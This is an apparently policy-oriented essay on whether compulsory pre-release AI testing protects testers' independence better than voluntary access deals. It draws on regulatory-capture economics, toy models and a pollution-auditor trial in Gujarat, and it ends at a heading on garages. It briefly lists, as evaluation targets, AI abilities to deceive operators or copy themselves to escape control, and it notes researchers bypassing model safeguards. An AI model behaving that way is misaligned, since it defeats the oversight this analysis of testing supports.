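# Whether compulsory AI testing makes testers more or less independent than voluntary access deals

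## What it means for an AI tester to be captured

In outside testing, an organisation other than the developer examines a powerful AI model for dangerous abilities. For example, the model might be able to break into computer networks without help or guide a novice through making a weapon. Governments run some of these testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Others are private, such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the leading companies' models. Most of this work depends on developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily giving testers access, which they may withdraw.

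A tester who needs a developer's goodwill to get access again has a motive to go easy on that developer. A law that compels access removes that motive, but it also gives companies a reason to fight for influence over the law and whoever applies it. Whether compulsion makes testers more or less independent depends on which pressure distorts their work more.

### What a tester does and what it needs

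In a typical pre-release test, the developer finishes training a model and gives the tester access to it some days or weeks before launch. Access is usually through an API, which lets outside software send the model requests and receive its answers. The tester asks the model expert questions, sets it practical tasks in a sealed-off computer environment, and tries to trick it into bypassing its safeguards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now UK AISI, listed four areas for such work: abilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The paper also stated that the institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for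 release decisions.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) splits an audit of an AI company into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. A tester can lose its independence at any of these stages. If the developer's staff suggested the questions, or ran the test and sent over the scores, the tester has lost some independence before anyone drafts a report. Stein and colleagues also say that an auditor needs capacity (people and money), competence and access. Money can buy capacity and competence, though not quickly, but under a voluntary deal only the developer can grant access.

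A tester needs access to the model in the form that the company means to release, early enough for the results to matter. It also needs a version with reduced safeguards, because a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will refuse the tester too, which hides what someone could learn from the model by breaking the safeguards later. It needs time from the developer's engineers when a connection fails or a score looks wrong. If access comes with a confidentiality agreement, the tester also needs permission to publish.

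Some private testers depend on developers for more than access to their models. METR receives computing credits from the labs it works with, according to Hatheway's opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). The credits are a tie to the labs, though they don't show that METR ever softened a result. They also give a displeased developer something else to withhold. A developer could apply pressure without ending the relationship, for example by sending the reduced-safeguard version of a model a week late.

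### Findings, rules and politics

A public body is captured when its decisions shift towards the interests of the firms it oversees and away from the public's. Economists have modelled capture formally, and it can happen without bribery. For AI testers, it helps to distinguish two forms of capture from another pressure that people often mistake for capture.

A tester's findings are captured when its tie to the firm leads it to look less hard, report less or word its results more mildly. This can happen to a private evaluator as easily as to a government one. Suppose a tester finds, a month before its access deal is up for renewal, that a new model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps to make a nerve agent. To protect the deal, the tester mentions "some uplift in chemistry tasks" in its published report and postpones the follow-up experiment that would have shown how much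 the model helps.

Capture of rules happens earlier, when firms shape the law, standard or guidance that fixes what gets tested, how, and with what result. Suppose a parliament orders tests of every model's hacking ability and leaves the details to a committee made up mostly of developers' employees. The committee decides that a model gets one attempt at each task and no software tools. Every model then passes, however honest and courageous the tester is.

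Political direction is pressure on a tester from its own government, and it may or may not serve the firms. If a minister in a public quarrel with one developer tells the state tester to examine that company's model first and brief newspapers on the worst result, the tester has lost its independence, but no firm has captured it. If the minister instead asked the tester to stay silent until a developer signed a deal for a new data centre, the same kind of pressure would serve that developer.

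A worry about capture surfaced in America in November 2026. Two unnamed former officials said in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the centre would mute its findings in deference to the industry; others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding, so for now it is evidence only of a channel for pressure.

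The distinction matters because compulsion affects each pressure differently. A right of access removes the developer's easiest way to punish an unwelcome finding. It does not protect the rules from influence, and probably gives developers more reason to try to shape them. A tester with compulsory powers will usually be part of the state or answer to it, so it is more exposed to pressure from ministers than a private evaluator with a contract.

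### From a deal to a release gate

"Voluntary" and "compulsory" are the ends of a scale with at least four steps on it.

The voluntary access deal, which either side can end, is at the bottom. The American scheme is of this kind. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly rules out reading this provision as authority for a compulsory licence or clearance. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies possible gaps: major developers may decline, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find dangers.

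A deal can also lapse for reasons that have little to do with either party. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI had no legal means of objecting. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

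A duty to give access goes one step further. The law lets a public tester demand access to a model, but the tester doesn't have to do so for every model, and the developer still decides when to release a model.

A duty to undergo testing means that no model above some threshold may go without an examination. This widens coverage, but the tester's independence depends largely on who picks and pays it. Stein and colleagues sort auditors into the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of the developer, such as public bodies. A law can make testing compulsory and still leave the job to auditors whom the developer hires. Such a tester fears losing a client instead of losing access, and Stein and colleagues cite earlier research in which private auditors with such conflicts of interest did poor work.

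The release gate is at the top. It is a legal power to delay or forbid a model's release based on test results. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight. That is hard to dispute as a point about safety, but consequences can weaken a tester's independence as well as strengthen it. A company has far more reason to contest a finding that blocks a launch than a critical report that nobody has to act on. It also has more reason to contest the rule behind the finding, years before the test takes place.

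The table sets out who controls what in the plainest version of each step. Actual laws mix them.

| | Deal either side can end | Duty to give access | Duty to undergo testing | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer | Public tester | Tester, under the law | Tester, under the law |
| Choice of tester | Developer and tester, by agreement | State | State, or developer from an approved list | State, or developer from an approved list |
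| Payment | Tester's funders, sometimes with help from the developer | State | State or developer | State or developer |
| Test rules | Both sides, by negotiation | Public tester | Legislature, regulator or standards body | Legislature, regulator or standards body |
| Publication | The contract; often the developer's approval | State, within secrecy law | State, within secrecy law | State, within secrecy law |
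| Consequences | Developer decides on release | Developer decides on release; state can punish a refusal of access | Developer decides on release; state can punish a failure to test | State can delay or forbid release |

A law takes control of access away from the developer, but its drafters can still let the developer keep several of the other entries, however strict it is. Both statutes and voluntary schemes may also concentrate power in someone other than the developer. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the standards.

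In December 2026 the United States and Britain had voluntary access deals. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers over model access and deployment among ten gaps in the British system. The European Union required providers to give access. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

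### Captured compared with what

Industry might capture the agency in charge of compulsory testing, as critics often argue. That is a reason to prefer voluntary deals only if a voluntary tester would have done better with the same company and model. Likewise, a softened report under a voluntary deal does not show that a statutory tester would have published a harsher one.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for a statutory agency by comparing it with what happened without one in June 2026. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way past the safeguards of two Anthropic models, and Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, and Anthropic shut them down for everybody. Public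 access to one of them returned on 30 June. It is unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claim. Rasser concludes that the lack of an agency had not kept corporate influence out, and that the task is to build an agency better insulated from that influence than the existing arrangements are.

Rasser calls this capture, which stretches the word. The order hurt the company under review, and the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so political direction might explain the order as much as Amazon's influence does. The comparison still holds, because a country without a compulsory tester still makes decisions about dangerous models, and somebody's interests shape those decisions.

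A serious argument against compulsory testing is that companies may well show more to a tester that cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making UK AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers, but warns that turning it into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical organisation. The argument is strongest against letting the tester itself block a model's release, and weaker against only requiring companies to give access, because one body can hold the right to examine a model while another decides what to do about the results.

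A clean test would give the same model to two equally skilled testers, one that had to ask for access and one that could demand it. There is little evidence of this kind for AI so far, and the European powers are only four months old as of December 2026. Part of the answer has to come from older industries that have inspectors and auditors.

### Signs of an independent tester

Capture of findings is hard to see from outside, because a mild report could mean that the model is safe or that the tester is timid. A tester's declaration of independence does not help much. It is more useful to look at what happens to adverse findings, meaning results that a developer would not want shared.

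A tester that has examined dozens of models and never reported a damaging finding invites suspicion, though it may simply have tested good models. Damaging findings don't always have to be published, since nobody should print a working recipe for a pathogen. It matters most that they reach an official with the power to act, but if they are reported only in private, outsiders have to take the tester's word for it.

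A tester's warning can change a release only if it comes beforehand. A later warning can at best prompt a repair, and if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download and keep it, the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

A complete report gives the size of an effect and the method behind it. It also states the limits on the testing, such as how many days the tester had, whether it received the version with reduced safeguards, and which questions it had to drop. These limits are the easiest part of a report to leave out without writing anything false.

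A tester's findings can also be blocked by the developer through a contract, by a minister, or by a secrecy law. A publication right, which lets the tester publish without the developer's approval, protects against the first of these but perhaps not the other two. The earlier American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted that when the administration settled the details of its new voluntary tests in August 2026, a White House official did not immediately explain how the government would report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By early November the White House had declined to give key documents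 about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. In this case the government was the obstacle to publication, even though the testing was voluntary for developers.

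## What economic models of regulation predict

Economists have modelled regulatory capture for more than fifty years, mostly with railways, oil refineries and polluting factories in mind. Some models deal with how companies influence the rules a regulator sets, and others with how they influence the findings it reports.

### Industries that want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler assumes that people pursue their interests in politics as rationally as they do in a market. The state can coerce, which no company can, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hamper competing products or fix prices. An industry often gains more from keeping out rivals than from a subsidy, because newcomers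 would claim a share of the subsidy. Stigler's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

Democracy allows this because people vote rarely and on all issues at once. Stigler estimated that America's oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year or more, and thought an informed public would have voted them down. But each voter lost too little to make studying the subject worthwhile, while the oil companies gained enough to campaign hard. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will have all ten working to elect somebody else, and won't win enough support to stay in office from voters who never noticed the costs they avoided.

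For AI, this suggests that developers will put far more effort than the public into the details of a testing law. It also suggests that an established developer might welcome compulsory testing if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. A company's support for a testing law is therefore weak evidence that the law is strict.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railways competed less with trucks and where roads were better, as his theory predicts. These factors explained about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. In a second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, only nine of 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, though all nine were in the predicted direction. Stigler also conceded that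 industries get less from politics than they ask for, because procedures cause delay, outsiders have a say and small firms get more than their share. For example, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

Later readers took the article to claim more than it did. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), the editors reject the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. One contributor to ProMarket's anniversary series denies the central claim and argues that regulators' beliefs about a rule's consequences nearly always matter a great deal. If that is right, it also matters who supplies the information behind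 those beliefs, and in AI much of it comes from developers.

Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners who favoured the industry. He proposed changing the commission's political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for serving the firms. For an AI tester, that would mean a budget and appointments that do not depend on the developers' approval.

### An agency that can hide what it knows

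Stigler says little about what happens inside an agency. Laffont and Tirole modeled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1991. Their model includes a firm, an agency and Congress.

The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. Congress reimburses the firm's costs and pays it extra for its effort to keep them down. An efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one, reach the expected costs with less effort, and still be paid for the effort it did not make. Economists call this gain a rent. The agency may find proof of the firm's true technology. If it does, it can give the proof to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

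An efficient firm will pay to keep the proof hidden, up to the value of its rent. Laffont and Tirole list several ways of paying. Cash bribes are rare. Hopes of a later job in the industry are more common, as are friendships, campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency, and an agreement not to criticise the agency in public. All of these are inefficient, because of legal risk among other things, so a favour that the agency values at $1 costs the firm more than that, say $(1 + λ). Congress can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for reporting, provided that

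(1 + λ) × reward ≥ rent.

Suppose the secret is worth $100 million to the firm, and a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $2, so that λ is 1. Congress then has to offer the agency $50 million for the proof. Because that is expensive, Congress also reduces the rent. It offers any firm that claims to be inefficient a contract closer to plain reimbursement, with less reward for cutting costs, so that an efficient firm gains less by pretending to be inefficient. This creates some real inefficiency, because a firm that truly has poor technology makes less effort to save money.

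An AI tester is in a similar position. If it has watched an AI model complete the steps of a cyberattack, it can report them or call the results inconclusive, but it would struggle to fake a working attack. The economic model suggests two ways to protect such a tester: reward it for damaging findings, and reduce what the developer stands to lose from any single report. A release gate increases that potential loss, because one report could block a launch. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that higher stakes make capture more likely.

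Laffont and Tirole also have a result that appears to favour a gate. If Congress can do without an inefficient firm, it can offer only the contract that suits an efficient firm and shut down any firm that cannot accept it. An efficient firm then gains nothing by posing as inefficient, so its rent disappears and nobody has a reason to bribe the agency. This policy becomes more attractive as agencies become easier to influence.

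However, the policy resists capture because nothing depends on the agency's report, and in the simplest version the agency has no role. At an AI release gate, the decision may depend entirely on the tester's report. The nearest equivalent to the policy would be to block release until the developer proves its model safe, since the developer would then gain nothing from a tester's silence. But safety is harder to prove than danger, because a tester can show that a model did something harmful but can hardly show that no user will ever get it to do so. Under such a rule, the developer would press the tester to certify good results rather than hide bad ones.

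In the model, the agency can help a group only by concealing information from Congress, so groups that gain from concealment have influence and consumers who would benefit from the truth do not. Two groups with different aims can therefore reinforce each other. In one example, environmentalists want a factory to produce less, and the factory wants to keep its rent. Both do better if Congress stays uninformed, so the factory's profits can rise when the environmentalists become stronger. Similarly, in AI testing, a minister who wanted a national AI company to look successful could add to the company's pressure on testers.

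Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, and admit that this is an oversimplification. Their model covers capture of an agency's findings, but not of the rules the agency follows. It can show how to make an agency report honestly, but honest reporting doesn't help if developers have already persuaded the legislature to require the wrong tests.

### Voluntary agreements and the threat of law

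A company may accept a voluntary agreement because it expects something worse if it refuses. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modelled polluters who bargain with a regulator under threat of legislation. They developed the idea in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

Suppose that a law would cost a company 50, and that the company thinks the law has a 40% chance of passing if talks on a voluntary agreement fail. Refusing to agree then has an expected cost of 20, so the company will accept any agreement that costs it less than 20. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, it will accept only agreements that cost less than 5. An agreement may still benefit the public, because a company that can choose its own methods may achieve more for the same money, and the government saves on administration. But the government cannot get the company to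 accept an agreement that costs more than the law's expected cost, and a company that negotiates well will get one that costs less.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that act before anybody bargains. Consumers could campaign for a law, but organising takes money and effort, so companies voluntarily do just enough to keep them from starting. For example, if a strict law would be worth 30 to consumers and a campaign would cost them 20, they would campaign and come out 10 ahead. But if the industry first makes improvements worth 11, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost, so consumers don't campaign. They end up with 11 instead of 10, and the industry avoids a strict law by providing about a third of what the law would have given them. If a campaign cost only 5, the industry would have to offer more than 25.

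There is some evidence for this. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals where membership had grown. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking tougher rules, most strongly when every company in an industry had joined.

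In AI, the threat of regulation usually applies to the whole industry, which gives each developer a reason to leave voluntary testing to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms will join an agreement to avoid a tax on all of them, even though others free-ride. A voluntary testing scheme could therefore survive without every developer, and those that stay out might be the ones whose models most need testing.

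Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is more pessimistic, arguing that governments may use voluntary programmes as weak substitutes when political opposition has already made a stronger measure impossible. Developers who sign a voluntary access deal for AI models because they fear a law have reason to put up with an unwelcome report, but those who sign after defeating a law can walk away at little risk.

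### Why cooperation and capture grow together

A tester and a developer usually expect to deal with each other again. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) and the same authors' book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) explain why repeated dealings can help an inspector or corrupt one. They start from a game by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a factory emits sulphur and an agency decides how strictly to enforce the rules.

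If the factory makes a real effort to clean up and the agency is flexible about details, 100 tons of sulphur stay out of the air and the factory pays $2 million. If the factory exploits the agency's flexibility, it pays $1 million and only 50 tons stay out of the air. If the agency waits until the factory has found its own way to clean up and then also demands the equipment in the rulebook, the total is 125 tons and the factory pays $4 million. If both sides are hostile, the result is 75 tons and $3 million. In a single encounter, each side does better by being hostile, whatever the other does, so both end up hostile even though both would have preferred to cooperate.

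When the two sides meet repeatedly, each can cooperate for as long as the other does and retaliate against cheating. This sustains cooperation if both care enough about the future, which depends partly on how likely they are to meet again.

The conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also suit corrupt bargains. People who meet often can gradually learn whether to trust each other with a favour, and a favour is worth more if it will be repeated. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that an agency tended to cooperate with companies when it oversaw few of them, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited many inspectors from that industry. The pattern fits healthy cooperation and capture equally well. AI testing meets several of these conditions, since there are only a handful of leading developers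 and few teams able to examine their models. The usual protections against capture, such as rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, would also make cooperation harder.

Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a kind of sympathy, in which the agency gives a weight α to the firm's welfare and 1 − α to its own mission. A little sympathy can be good because it stops the agency from making pointless demands of a firm that is already cooperating, but too much makes the agency tolerate cheating. Textbook models commonly use payoffs of 5 for exploiting somebody who cooperates, 0 for the victim, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual hostility. With these payoffs, the agency tolerates a cheating firm once 5α is greater than 1 (α above 0.2), but stops exploiting a cooperating firm only once 5(1 − α) is less than 3 (α above 0.4). The harmful effect of sympathy therefore appears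 at a lower α than the helpful one, though other payoffs can reverse the order.

One proposed remedy for capture is to bring in a third party, such as an environmental group or a trade union. It would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the same right to go to court. A firm would then have to win over the third party as well as the regulator. If there were several such groups, the firm would have to win over each of them for the same benefit. A group that gave in to the firm would also risk losing its place to a rival.

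Ayres and Braithwaite argue that excluding campaigners encourages them to attack every company regardless of the facts, which is the obvious worry about including them. A group without information cannot tell an honest firm from a cheat, so its best move is always to attack, whereas an informed group can be fair. They know of one study that appears to contradict them, in which Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where workers were more involved. But the study measured involvement by the number of complaints, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for a third party purely theoretical and ask for real trials.

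In AI testing, a third party with full information would see dangerous results and trade secrets, so it would probably have to be a small vetted body rather than a campaign group. Under a voluntary access deal, the developer could refuse it access. A law could give it a right of access, an advantage of compulsion that depends little on the tester's own courage.

### A tester decides whether to soften a report

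None of these works describes an AI tester, but some of their parts can be combined into a simple model of one. The illustration below uses made-up numbers.

Suppose a tester finds something damaging. Reporting it in full is worth r to the tester, for its reputation and conscience. Access to the developer's models is worth V in each round of testing. The tester values the next round at a fraction d of the present one, because it is impatient and there may be no next round. The developer permanently ends access with probability p after a damaging report, but continues it after a mild one.

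If the tester loses access, it loses dV in the next round, d²V in the one after, and so on. These losses add up to dV/(1 − d). The tester therefore softens its report when

dpV/(1 − d) > r.

If r is 8, V is 10 and d is 0.8, future access is worth 0.8 × 10 / 0.2 = 40. The tester softens if 40p is greater than 8, so the break-even value of p is 0.2. A tester who privately believes that a harsh report carries a one-in-four risk of losing access therefore softens the report, even if the developer makes no threat. The threshold is the same if every round produces a damaging finding, because a tester who softens each time also gives up r each time.

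In the formula, the tester tolerates a higher risk of losing access if honest reporting is worth more to it or if it depends less on any one developer. If a funder doubles the value of honest reporting to 16, the break-even risk rises to 0.4. If the tester works with five developers and each one's access is worth only 2 a round, it loses 8 in total when one expels it. That equals the original value of honest reporting, so the tester breaks even only if expulsion is certain. A longer relationship makes the tester more likely to soften its findings. With d at 0.9, future access is worth 90, and a 9% risk of losing it is enough to make the tester do so.

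Compulsory access sets p to zero, so the tester reports in full whatever the other values are. This is the strongest theoretical argument for compulsion. A field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar idea outside AI. But a law removes only the risk that the developer ends access. If a government cuts the tester's budget after a developer complains, the budget replaces V in the formula, and the tester again has a reason not to report in full.

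### A fight over the rules

Economists often model fights over rules as a contest, named after Gordon Tullock, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and its opponents spend y, the firm wins with probability x/(x + y).

A firm and its opponents each spend until another dollar would add less than a dollar to their expected gain, so they spend in proportion to what they stand to gain. Suppose a law requires developers to give testers access, and that getting weak rules instead of strict ones is worth 30 to the firm, while getting strict rules is worth 10 to its opponents. The firm then spends about 5.6, its opponents spend about 1.9, and the firm wins 75% of the time.

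If the law becomes a release gate, strict rules could delay a launch, so the firm's stake rises to 90. If the opponents' stake stays at 10, the firm spends 8.1 and wins 90% of the time. Its opponents cut their spending to 0.9 because they now have little hope of winning.

This result depends on the gate raising one side's stake much more than the other's. But a gate might also prevent a disaster, which would raise the public's stake in strict rules. If the opponents' stake also rose to 30, the firm would win 75% of the time, as before. Stigler's argument is a reason to doubt that it would rise so far, because millions of people with a small interest each rarely organise. A few well-funded safety groups could still change the odds. American companies and safety campaigners have both spent heavily on AI legislation, so it is too simple to assume that the public barely lobbies.

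### When compulsion comes out ahead

Compulsory testing is better than a voluntary deal if softened findings under the deal lose more information than weakened rules under a law. Suppose that honest tests are worth 1 under strict rules and 0.4 under weak ones. A duty to give access produces strict rules 25% of the time and weak rules 75% of the time, so it is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 on average. A release gate produces strict rules only 10% of the time, so it is worth 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.46. Suppose also that tests under a voluntary deal are as strict as the public would want, but that softened findings halve their value to 0.5. The duty to give access is then slightly better than the deal, and the gate is slightly worse.

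If testers under a voluntary deal rarely soften their findings, the deal might score 0.9, and either law would produce less honest information. If they soften most damaging findings, the deal might score 0.3, and either law would produce more. These scores measure only how much honest information the tests produce. A country might reasonably prefer a gate even if it scores lower, because a gate also provides a way to act on that information.

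The comparison so far is biased toward the voluntary deal, because it assumes that developers fight over rules only when there is a law. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies offer voluntary restraint to avoid a stricter law, so they want that restraint to cost them as little as possible. Developers who lobby to keep testing voluntary also keep their role in negotiating the tests. If they get weak tests as often as they would under a duty to give access, the deal loses value from both weak tests and softened findings, and is worth only 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28.

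| | Developers leave the voluntary tests alone | Developers weaken the voluntary tests too |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access deal | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Duty to give access | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Release gate | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Both laws now come out ahead, because weak rules are no longer a cost of compulsion alone.

Successful lobbying against a law can also change how testers behave. While a law is likely, a developer that cuts off a critical tester risks provoking the legislature, so the tester's chance of losing access might be only 0.1. In the example above, its expected loss is then 4, and it reports in full because it gains 8 from honesty. If the industry defeats the bill and the chance rises to 0.4, the expected loss is 16 and the same tester softens its report. Some of the honesty seen under voluntary deals may therefore depend on the threat of a law that developers are lobbying against.

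Lobbying also affects which laws pass. If the stakes in the vote on a bill match those in the fight over its rules, a bill for access passes one time in four, and a bill for a release gate one time in ten. Campaigners who insist on the gate would then be left with the voluntary deal more often than those who ask only for access.

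## Experiments on inspectors and auditors who depend on the firms they check

No experiment has compared AI testers who need a developer's goodwill with testers who don't. But researchers have studied the same kind of dependence among pollution auditors in India, garages that test cars in New York State and stock analysts on Wall Street. The law required the pollution audits and the car tests, whereas company managers could stop talking to an analyst they disliked. The studies look at how honest examiners are when the party they examine chooses them, pays them or controls what they see. None directly compares compulsory with voluntary access.

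### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, samples its waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that submits no report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

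The plant hires and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this, the scheme allows a team to audit at most 15 plants a year and a firm to audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can strike off an auditor who files false reports. These rules did not work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an average audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

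In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new arrangement and left 240 under the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new arrangement |
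|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Plant hires the auditor | Researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | Plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | Central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checking | Board gives reports little scrutiny | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Second-year pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

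Because auditors were assigned at random, a plant could not drop a strict auditor for a lenient one, and a reputation for leniency no longer brought an auditor work. The flat fee was high enough to pay for real measurements and did not depend on the results.

Staff from engineering colleges checked the auditors' work by arriving unannounced, typically about ten days later, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges never audited these plants, so they did not depend on them for business. In the second year the researchers used these "backchecks" to set the auditors' pay. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

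Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited plants under the ordinary arrangement, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check them. At those plants, auditors had reported 93% of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings at 75% to 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

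The auditors were making numbers up. They reported a cluster of readings just under the limit, but the engineers did not find one. The engineers would have found the same cluster if plants had cleaned up only as much as they had to, or if the state had set the limit where plants could narrowly meet it, a possible sign of capture of the rules. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

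Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Auditors still fudged some results, putting 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant was no longer their customer, so recruiting better auditors does not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own reports over the two years and found that those written under the new arrangement were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

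### What the Gujarat trial can and cannot separate

The trial tested all these changes together because there were too few plants to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the changes would have done little without the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can pocket the money. An auditor who is checked but still depends on plants for work has a reason to be lenient. And an auditor whom the state assigns at too low a fee can't afford to take the samples.

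There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new arrangement. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new arrangement rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) This suggests the bonus mattered, but it started for everyone at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they realised engineers might turn up there too.

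The 80% fall was measured in the last season of the second year, when all four parts were in place, so it cannot be credited to random assignment or central payment alone. A government that copied only the assignment of auditors might see a much smaller fall.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new arrangement, mostly because waste water was cleaner. This is a bigger difference than it sounds, because readings varied enormously. For one common measure of organic waste, one standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit at plants whose water got no further treatment. But a few very dirty plants account for much of the average fall. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the estimated fall is 0.11 standard deviations.

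The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because they were the most likely to be punished. The board threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

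The most important fact about this trial for AI is that audits were compulsory for both groups. Plants could not legally refuse an audit, so the law had already removed the threat at the centre of the softening model. But they could still refuse any particular auditor, and that was enough to corrupt the reports. The trial is therefore strong evidence that compulsory testing can leave the tester dependent, and that a state can fix much of the problem without giving up compulsion. It does not show whether voluntary audits would have been better or worse, since no plant had them.

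The audits were compulsory, but about 30% of plants submitted none in each year of the trial. Some had closed or said that the rules did not cover them, and others risked a penalty. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the plants that stayed out included especially dirty ones under the ordinary arrangement. Companies also sued, unsuccessfully, to have the whole requirement scrapped, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports.

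### Garages that car owners can choose

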